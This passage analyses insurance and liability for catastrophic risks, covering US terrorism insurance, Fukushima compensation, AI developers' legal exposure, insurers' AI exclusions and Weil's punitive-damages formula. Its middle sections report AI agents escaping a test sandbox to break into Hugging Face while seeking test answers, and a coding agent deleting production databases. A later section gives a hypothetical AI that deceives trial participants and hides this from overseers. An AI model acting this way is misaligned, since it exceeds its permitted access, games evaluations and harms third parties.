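This resembles the second layer of American nuclear insurance, which reactor operators also fund after an accident. But the nuclear scheme charges the owners of about a hundred reactors, who can inspect and criticise one another. The terrorism surcharge would fall on every business with an eligible policy, including those that had declined terrorism cover, and a shopkeeper in Nebraska has no influence over security at a stadium in New York.

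### What the Act did for cover

The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that terrorism insurance became widely available again after 2002, and mostly affordable. Between 60% and 80% of eligible customers now have it, depending on the measure, although the Treasury has seen some decline. Insurers charge nothing extra for about a third of this cover. The Treasury estimates that they have collected $64.1bn in terrorism premiums since 2003, or between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the eligible lines. The figure excludes captives, which are insurers that companies own to insure themselves.

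The duty to offer cover and the federal money started together, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Without the money, the duty might have driven insurers out of city centres. Federal money alone might have brought many of them back, but they could still have excluded terrorism.

The government has never certified an attack or paid anything under the Act, so nobody knows how well the program would work after a disaster or whether insurers still need it. The program lapsed for 12 days in January 2015 because Congress renewed it late, but that was too short to show how insurers would behave without it.

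Insurers bear more of the risk than they used to, because their deductibles grow with their premiums, and eligible premiums reached $327bn in 2025. If an attack as costly as the one in 2001 hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, the deductibles would absorb the entire loss. Real attacks hit some insurers much harder than others, so the government would probably still pay something.

Cover for the most destructive attacks is less secure. Insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks if they exclude the same causes of damage when terrorists are not involved. The government pays only a share of what insurers owe, so an exclusion in the private policy also removes the federal money. But state law requires workers' compensation to cover terrorism and sets no limit on the total payout, so employees injured in a chemical attack could be covered even if damage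 to the building next door was not.

The program was described as temporary but is likely to continue into the 2030s. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it for seven years beyond its current end date of December 2027. The House bill would also double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029. A proposed amendment would have renewed the program for only five years and raised the $200 million trigger, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differ, so Congress still has to agree on one version (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

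### Did it make anyone safer?

There is little reason to think the Act reduced the harm from terrorism. Congress wanted the Act to keep construction and lending going. It pays for no inspections and sets no security standards. The Treasury must report to Congress every two years on the availability, price and uptake of cover, but not on whether insured buildings have become safer.

Some insurers do vary their prices by risk. Trout cites evidence of price differences between sectors, and an industry that models terrorism risk has developed since 2001. Places of worship pay a larger share of their premiums for terrorism cover than other policyholders do. But charging a synagogue more for its risk of attack encourages it to buy better locks only if the locks lower the price. Even then, attackers may choose another target.

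Under the Act, the federal government charges nothing for its cover. Suppose an insurer's customers include a stadium, and each year there is a 0.5% chance of an attack there that would cost the government $4 billion. The expected cost to the government is $20 million a year. If the stadium's owner took a precaution that halved the risk, a government that charged for its cover could cut the premium by $10 million. Because the premium is zero either way, neither the insurer nor the owner gets any of that saving. After an attack, the insurer would have to help repay the government by collecting a surcharge from its customers, but with 3% of the market it would collect only about 3% of the total.

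The deductible leaves the insurer with a reason to prevent smaller losses. An insurer with $10 billion of eligible premiums pays all of the first $2 billion, so preventing a $500 million attack saves it the full $500 million. Above the deductible, it saves only 20 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. It can also protect itself by covering fewer buildings in the same district, but this doesn't make the people in those buildings safer.

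A government could charge insurers up front for a backstop and vary the price by risk. The Congressional Research Service lists up-front premiums as a reform option but describes them as a substantial change to the program. They would be hard to set because officials would face the same uncertainty that drove insurers out in 2001. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help governments set these prices, but says the markets need considerable work first. He expects a well-designed backstop to raise minimum safety standards and a badly designed one to create severe moral hazard.

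The American scheme is a weak test of that warning. Nobody has measured whether building owners became less careful after 2002, and most of them probably never think about the federal share. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, would know far more than its insurer about the worst things its models could do, and it could change how likely they were. Free public cover for those losses would remove a much larger incentive to take care than it does for a building owner.

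### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan's law on nuclear accidents looked stricter than America's because it made the operator strictly liable, with no limit on what it owed. But the operator had to hold only 120 billion yen of financial security for each site, about $1.5bn at 2011 exchange rates. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation.

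The private nuclear policy didn't cover earthquakes or tsunamis. The Japanese government covered them instead, up to the same 120 billion yen, for a small fee that did not depend on how well a plant could withstand a tsunami. Private insurers therefore had no financial reason to ask about the sea defences at Fukushima, and the government's fee gave TEPCO no reason to improve them. The government paid its 120 billion yen later in 2011, little more than 1% of the eventual compensation.

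The law contained an exemption for exceptionally severe natural disasters, but the government didn't apply it. TEPCO therefore owed its victims several times its pre-accident net assets of roughly 3 trillion yen. It also had to stabilise the ruined reactors and buy fuel to replace the electricity they had produced.

An ordinary bankruptcy would have been bad for the victims, because TEPCO's bondholders had a prior claim on its assets. In September 2011 the government instead created a public body, the Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation, to keep TEPCO in business and fund the compensation. The state gives the corporation bonds to cash as victims' claims fall due. TEPCO repays the money gradually out of its profits, and Japan's other nuclear operators contribute yearly, but the state pays the interest. In 2012 the state also put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took a majority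 of the voting rights.

"Unlimited liability" therefore meant that a state-controlled company would pay compensation for decades with money advanced by the state. Victims received much more than TEPCO could have paid in 2011. Electricity customers and the other operators have paid part of the compensation, although they did not cause the accident. Shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares, and bondholders lost nothing.

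Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts that liability beyond the 3 trillion yen TEPCO could pay would not make it more careful, so a legal cap at that amount would have given it the same incentive as no cap. The American system caps liability at about $16bn per accident but requires the industry to provide the money. The American rule was stricter than Japan's about how much money an operator had to arrange in advance.

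It is harder to say whether TEPCO's limited assets led it to take too little care. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above the plant's defences. Managers doubted the calculation and asked outside experts to review the method, and the company built no new sea wall before the accident. Suppose a wall would have cost 50 billion yen and protected the plant for 30 years, and a failure would have cost the public 10 trillion yen. The second column includes only the 3 trillion yen TEPCO could lose.

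| Yearly chance of a large enough tsunami | Expected saving to TEPCO over 30 years | Expected saving to the public over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 billion yen | 300 billion yen |
| 1 in 3,000 | 30 billion yen | 100 billion yen |

At 1 in 1,000, the wall was worth building even for a company that could lose only 3 trillion yen, but at 1 in 3,000 it was worth building for the public and not for TEPCO. The probabilities and the cost of the wall are invented, and the calculation ignores interest. It suggests that limited assets may explain part of the decision, but managers who didn't believe the wave was coming would not have built the wall even if TEPCO could have paid for all the damage. An insurer that had promised to pay several trillion yen might have taken the engineers more seriously, but no insurer had promised that.

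Managers held personally liable can't cover losses this large either. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, a sum no individual could pay. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

### Risks that insurers had considered and risks they had not

Trout reviews how insurers coped with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they price a catastrophe fairly well when they know they are covering it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is, but do badly when nobody has considered the risk.

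His neatest comparison is the COVID-19 pandemic, which hit several kinds of insurance at once. Life insurers use past epidemics to plan for years with many extra deaths, and European rules make them hold capital for such years. They came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some had believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. The pandemic also surprised cyber insurers.

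The distinction between considered and unconsidered risks is useful, but it makes insurers look better than they were. By 2001, terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center once, in 1993, and insurers had paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers had enough information to ask what a larger attack would cost, but they kept covering terrorism without charging for it. TEPCO's engineers had also considered the risk of a tsunami at Fukushima and calculated how high it would be. If a risk counts as unconsidered whenever the people in charge ignored it, the rule that insurers handle considered risks well is nearly true by definition.

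Insurers' success with known risks also depends on keeping only a small part of those risks. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect nuclear insurers and exclusions protect cyber insurers. Their record shows that they can price the part of a catastrophe they agree to cover, but it gives little evidence of how they would price the rest. Life insurance is his best example because a life insurer normally pays in full when a policyholder dies in an epidemic.

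Trout worries that AI risk now resembles terrorism risk before 2001. Many ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may be covering AI catastrophes without having charged for that coverage. He recommends exercises in which insurers estimate what they would owe in a particular disaster. The terrorism program already requires such exercises. For 2026, the Treasury had insurers estimate their property, injury and cyber losses from an imagined attack on Ashburn, Virginia, a data-centre hub.

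Insurers can learn about a risk from such exercises and still refuse to cover it. Trout expects insurers that learn about catastrophic AI risk to write new exclusions, as they did for terrorism after seeing what it could cost. They offered terrorism cover again only after a law required it and the government promised to share the losses.

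## AI developers in 2026: what they can be sued for and what they can insure

Frontier developers are already liable for some of the harm their models cause. In the United States, a person injured by an AI model can sue its developer under the same general rules that apply to injuries from trucks or chemical plants. But courts have barely begun to apply those rules to AI, and the largest developers can't buy much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover for AI risks of up to about $300 million, which is about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a single copyright case.

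### Negligence and product liability

Tort law, the rules on compensating people for accidental harm, comes mostly from the states and their judges. A 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how it would apply to large-scale damage from AI. Developers owe other people reasonable care when they build, store, test and release a model, and a developer that takes too little already runs a serious legal risk. The risk grows if it omits precautions that its leading rivals take, such as rigorous testing for dangerous abilities.

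A victim suing a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Causation is hardest to prove when somebody misuses a model. If a criminal uses one to attack a hospital's computers, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the damage. According to the primer, states will probably differ considerably in how they treat this argument, so a developer might owe heavy damages in one state and nothing in another.

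The kind of harm could matter even more in a large accident. Most states restrict negligence claims by strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Suppose an AI agent takes down a payment network for two days, and 100,000 shops lose $5,000 each in sales, for a total of $500 million. The developer might owe the shops nothing. Its liability insurer would then have no financial reason to prevent the outage, even if the policy limit were high.

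Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they would usually have to show that a product was defective, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several similar ones in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the ruling.

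AI developers probably have less legal protection than earlier internet companies did. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics argues in a report, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that Section 230 may not help AI companies much, because they contribute to the content themselves.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

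California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If a violation hurt people or property, the attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty could have been as much as $100 million.

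Two lesser-known clauses of the bill addressed ways companies avoid paying for harm. One would have voided contract terms that passed the liability on to customers, and the other would have let courts collect from affiliated companies if a developer had designed its corporate structure to avoid liability. But the bill didn't require insurance, and victims would still have had to bring their own claims under ordinary tort law. The frontier AI law that California did pass, in 2025, relies on reports and small fines.

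Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Gabriel Weil's proposed reform of tort law goes further. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about the model. Those documents might contain information about the model's risks, but insurers would have little use for it because the developer would no longer be liable for those errors.

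### What people have sued AI companies for

The cumulative number of lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, from a small base, according to figures that CSIS takes from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. Most of the suits are unrelated to the catastrophes that worry advocates of compulsory insurance.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, wants at least $110 million from Google. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) recounts how Google's AI-written search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, which says customers then left. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a discount. Google's summary and the airline's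 chatbot both confidently stated something false, but the amounts differ so much that an insurer that knew exactly how often models do this would still have trouble predicting the size of a claim.

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida was the first, filing a complaint on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing its risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit pleads negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices, fraud and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A ruling on the strict liability count could help settle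 whether a chatbot is a product.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

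### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. About 700 of the agents escaped from what was supposed to be an isolated environment and took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, which makes this case much closer to the accidents that third-party insurance would cover. The break-in led to at least two lawsuits, but neither includes a claim to compensate Hugging Face.

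Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

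This removes one defense without making the developer strictly liable. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer system or causes others to. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for what its agents did and still deny that it knew they would do it. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of that knowledge, only proof that OpenAI should have contained the agents better.

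LASST may also have trouble showing that it is the right plaintiff. It says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

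California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case against OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

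California is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted, for example, each person who read a misleading promise about safety.

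OpenAI's insurers have little at stake in those penalties because California law forbids insurers to pay fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. The ban makes sense as a deterrent, since the company has to pay from its own money. But if a state wants insurers to monitor developers, the developers must face claims that insurers are allowed to pay.

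A claim for compensation might not have been large either. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected. An insurer that judged OpenAI by claims paid would therefore see little sign of danger, even though agents with the same abilities could have done much more damage if they had broken into a hospital's computer systems.

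The nuclear regulator dealt with this problem by collecting reports of near-accidents as well as accidents. AI insurers would need similar reports. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents while telling investigators about more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are right, an insurer relying on public reports would have known about only about a third of the incidents.

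### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its 1985 law on defective products. The new directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it states that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Courts can order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Each member state has to write these rules into its own law, so victims will sue under national law.

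The directive should help a person harmed by a medical chatbot's advice, but it does much less for the victims of an accident like the one in July. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also concerns products on the market, and OpenAI said the breach primarily involved an internal research model. If a model causes damage before release, its developer may owe nothing under the directive.

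A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to prove negligence. The European Commission decided to withdraw it in 2025, and Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament chose not to challenge the decision. Victims the product rules don't cover will have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

### Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies

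Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when outsiders sue over injury, property damage or defamation. When such a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, insurers call its cover for AI risk "silent". The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover is covered this way.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the two main forms are CG 40 47, which removes cover for both physical harm and defamation and similar claims, and CG 40 48, which removes cover only for defamation and similar claims. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to product liability. The exclusions apply to any injury "arising out of" generative AI, and the National Law Review warns that an insurer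 may not need to show that AI was the only cause.

Some insurers wrote their own AI exclusions. W.R. Berkley's covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim just because the person suing mentioned AI. A broad exclusion could also affect developers, because a hospital whose policy won't pay for an AI model's mistake has more reason to seek compensation from the company that made the model.

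By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators have approved most of these filings. The count overstates how widely the exclusions are used, since one insurer may file in dozens of states and doesn't have to add an approved exclusion to its policies. AIG said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and had no plans to use the generative AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law says insurers have so far used AI exclusions sparingly, and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions written for cyberattacks or professional services.

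In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers, the head of broking at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" that would cause more uncertainty and more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. It negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an obvious interest in broad cover, but Marsh conceded in the letter that AI agents create some new risks that the industry has not yet worked out how to handle.

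Cyber insurers, by contrast, have added clauses confirming that a security failure still counts if AI caused it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for break-ins. When a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS, it used valid credentials, so there may have been no break-in for a policy to cover.

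Hugging Face did have an intruder, so its case fits a cyber policy more naturally. An insurer that pays such a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Cyber insurers could therefore sue AI developers, and they have more money and patience for a long case than most victims.

### What sellers of AI insurance test

A few companies sell the cover that ordinary policies are starting to exclude. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. In one case described by CSIS, Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, assesses how well a customer's model works and offers cover against a later decline in the model's performance. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI. CFC, another specialist insurer,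 added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents to businesses. The standard covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside auditors check whether a company meets it, and certified companies must repeat technical tests during the year. The nuclear mutual similarly requires its members to join the industry's safety institute, but AIUC's insurance and standard are both voluntary.

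Customers are the main reason an AI company would accept an insurer's oversight. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect users of its AI tools against copyright claims. Rivals made similar promises within months, and smaller companies that couldn't afford to do so bought insurance instead, so that large customers would sign contracts with them. The argument is persuasive for harm to customers, who can refuse to buy. Pressure from customers gives developers little reason to insure against harm to strangers, such as people whose computers an AI agent might break into, because strangers aren't buying anything from the developer.

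Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so like Trout they would benefit if more companies had to buy insurance. They acknowledge that insurers still lack good ways to model the risks of frontier AI and can't effectively reward safe behaviour without them. Saying so also helps them promote AIUC, which is developing such models. Testudo has a similar interest. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it.

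If he is right, developers don't behave like Shavell's judgment-proof company, which has no reason to insure losses it would never have to pay. They might want cover to reassure customers and investors, or because they expect to lose lawsuits they can afford to pay for. It's harder to know how much they would buy once they saw the price.

The new policies can have large gaps. Some cover only a named model, and only while the customer uses it for a declared purpose. That condition is reasonable for a mortgage tool, but a frontier developer sells one model for thousands of purposes and is always training the next. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which, read literally, could rule out nearly every large language model. Anthropic tells investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

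Timing can also weaken an insurer's interest in safety. Policies for company directors and professional errors usually cover claims made during the policy year, as Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains. If a developer trains an unsafe model this year and victims sue in three years, a different insurer may have to pay. The current insurer can save money by declining to renew the policy, which is much easier than making the model safe.

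### The developers' own cover

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged $300 million of cover through Aon, though the company may have bought more since. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, said at the time that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models. He thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but couldn't afford 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from one developer's mistake.

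The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. According to CSIS's summary, two of the failures were the size of the largest possible loss and the difficulty of knowing what the customer is doing, but the summary is inconsistent about the third. Better inspection would help insurers know what customers are doing, but it would reduce the largest possible loss only if it also led developers to limit what a model could do.

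Developers protect themselves partly through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $20 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most 1% of its loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and others make an exception for intellectual property claims. Contracts don't bind third parties, so a developer can't remove its liability to them by rewriting its terms.

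OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered insuring themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside part of the roughly $60bn it had raised. Both companies have reportedly looked at setting up captives, or in-house insurers. A captive can set aside money for claims and buy reinsurance, but it is poorly placed to inspect the developer's work. Its engineers would report to the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check, and the developer would lose the same amount after an accident whether or not the captive paid.

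Anthropic described the problem to investors in autumn 2026, in the registration statement for its share sale. The statement's summary of risks, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, warns that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". According to the full text, there may be no single insurer with the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the further warning that the same may be true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

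In its filing, Anthropic lists misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour and their use in dangerous settings as possible sources of liability, the National Law Review reports. Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, so the warnings don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The statement about insurance is more informative, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it and investors could sue if it misdescribed the market.

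Press reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before the sale. A company worth that much could pay $100bn of damages by selling new shares, but this may not remove the need for compulsory insurance, because most of its value consists of profits that investors expect in the future. If an accident led the government to shut down its models and customers to leave, its value could fall by 95%, from $1.5 trillion to $75bn. The company could therefore be able to pay for nearly any ordinary lawsuit but be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owed, after an accident of that kind.

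### How much insurers inspect frontier developers

Insurers' current checks would tell them little about the risk of a catastrophe. Insurers often price AI policies by running simulated tasks to see how often a model makes mistakes. Hindustan Times calls this a de facto audit, and it may be a good one for a customer service bot. Underwriters also ask for records of bias tests, evaluation results, rules on human supervision, and model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits. Much of this is paperwork that the customer supplies, and it wouldn't show whether a test environment could contain hundreds of agents trying to escape.

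None of the insurers described here is known to send engineers to check a frontier developer's test environments, its defences against model theft, or its internal use of unreleased models. The outside reports on the Hugging Face breach came from people at two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and California's investigators obtained the larger count of incidents. An insurer could have asked the same questions before the breach, but the developer could have refused to answer and gone without insurance, since no law requires developers to have it.

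Current policy limits don't justify much more effort from insurers. If an insurer has $50 million at stake and a 1% chance each year of paying all of it, a precaution that halves the chance saves it $250,000 a year on average. At $300 million the saving is $1.5 million, which several insurers would probably share. Insurance officials say that even a small policy is valuable because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has assessed the risk. That assessment covers only the insurer's own possible loss, so a $50 million policy is not an endorsement of a company that could do $100 billion of damage. The compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout proposes would raise the amount insurers have at stake.

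David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, has suggested using the insurance that protects executives from personal liability. If staff reported a safety problem under the industry's voluntary accord on controls, he argued, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors. Executives who might have to pay damages themselves would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to make sure nobody reported it in writing. Some cyber insurers' lawyers already advise against written reports after a breach.

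## Gabriel Weil's proposal: strict liability and punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants juries to award punitive damages against AI developers when a model causes an accident that could easily have been much worse. The victims would get these damages on top of compensation for their injuries, to account for the larger harm that the developer risked. A lawsuit after a real catastrophe could be useless, because the developer would be bankrupt and the courts might have stopped working. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out the proposal, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice of a talk he gave that February, lists the same three parts.

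### The three parts

To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only whether the developer followed established safety practices. He compares this to a case in which an SUV driver hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. An AI developer could likewise follow every established practice and still release a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

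American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls this a modest step for a court, though he says judges would first have to accept a view of AI risk that they don't hold now.

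Developers would also need liability insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would estimate the most harm a model could do and set the required cover to match. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital to go without one. Weil wants this partly because executives who think a catastrophe is impossible won't fear damages they never expect to pay, while an insurer has to take the possibility more seriously. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a developer that owes nothing after an accident has nothing to insure.

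The punitive damages are the most unusual part of the proposal. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The participants would split that $2 billion as punitive damages, receiving $20 million each on top of $100,000 for their injuries. The developer would pay $2.01 billion in total for an accident that did $10 million of damage.

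### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive damages for one victim, *S*, as

*S = N · (Cₚ / Cₜ) · (Eₚ / Eₐ)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. *Cₚ* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *Cₜ* is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The *E* terms measure how closely preventing accidents is linked to preventing catastrophes. They cancel out if there is only one kind of accident.

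Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million a year. They also have a 10% chance each year of causing a related accident that a court could handle, such as AI agents escaping from a test and doing $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The expected compensable harm is $5 million a year. The hospital's $50 million loss is ten times that, so the developer owes punitive damages of ten times *N*, or $1 billion. It pays this about one year in ten, which averages $100 million a year, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

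The size of the smaller accident does not affect the punitive damages. An accident that did only $5 million of damage would still carry $1 billion in punitive damages, because the amount depends on how often such accidents give courts a chance to make the developer pay.

Weil's account of *Cₜ* is not quite consistent. He defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it means finding out how much compensable harm the system has done. If the jury used the actual $50 million, the award would fall to $100 million and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million a year, a tenth of the catastrophe's average annual cost. His drug trial example has the same problem. An award of $2bn charges the developer in full only if such an accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the award would have to be $20bn.

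Weil told the AXRP podcast that the scheme needs a high probability of at least one compensable accident before the catastrophe. The two readings give nearly the same answer when that probability is close to 100%, but their answers can differ greatly when accidents are rarer.

### How the award changes with the estimates

Nobody can measure either of the probabilities behind the $1bn award directly. This is what happens to it when each of them changes tenfold, for a catastrophe that still costs $1 trillion:

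| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Related accident: 1% a year | Related accident: 10% a year | Related accident: every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | $10bn | $1bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10bn | $1bn | $100m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1bn | $100m | $10m |

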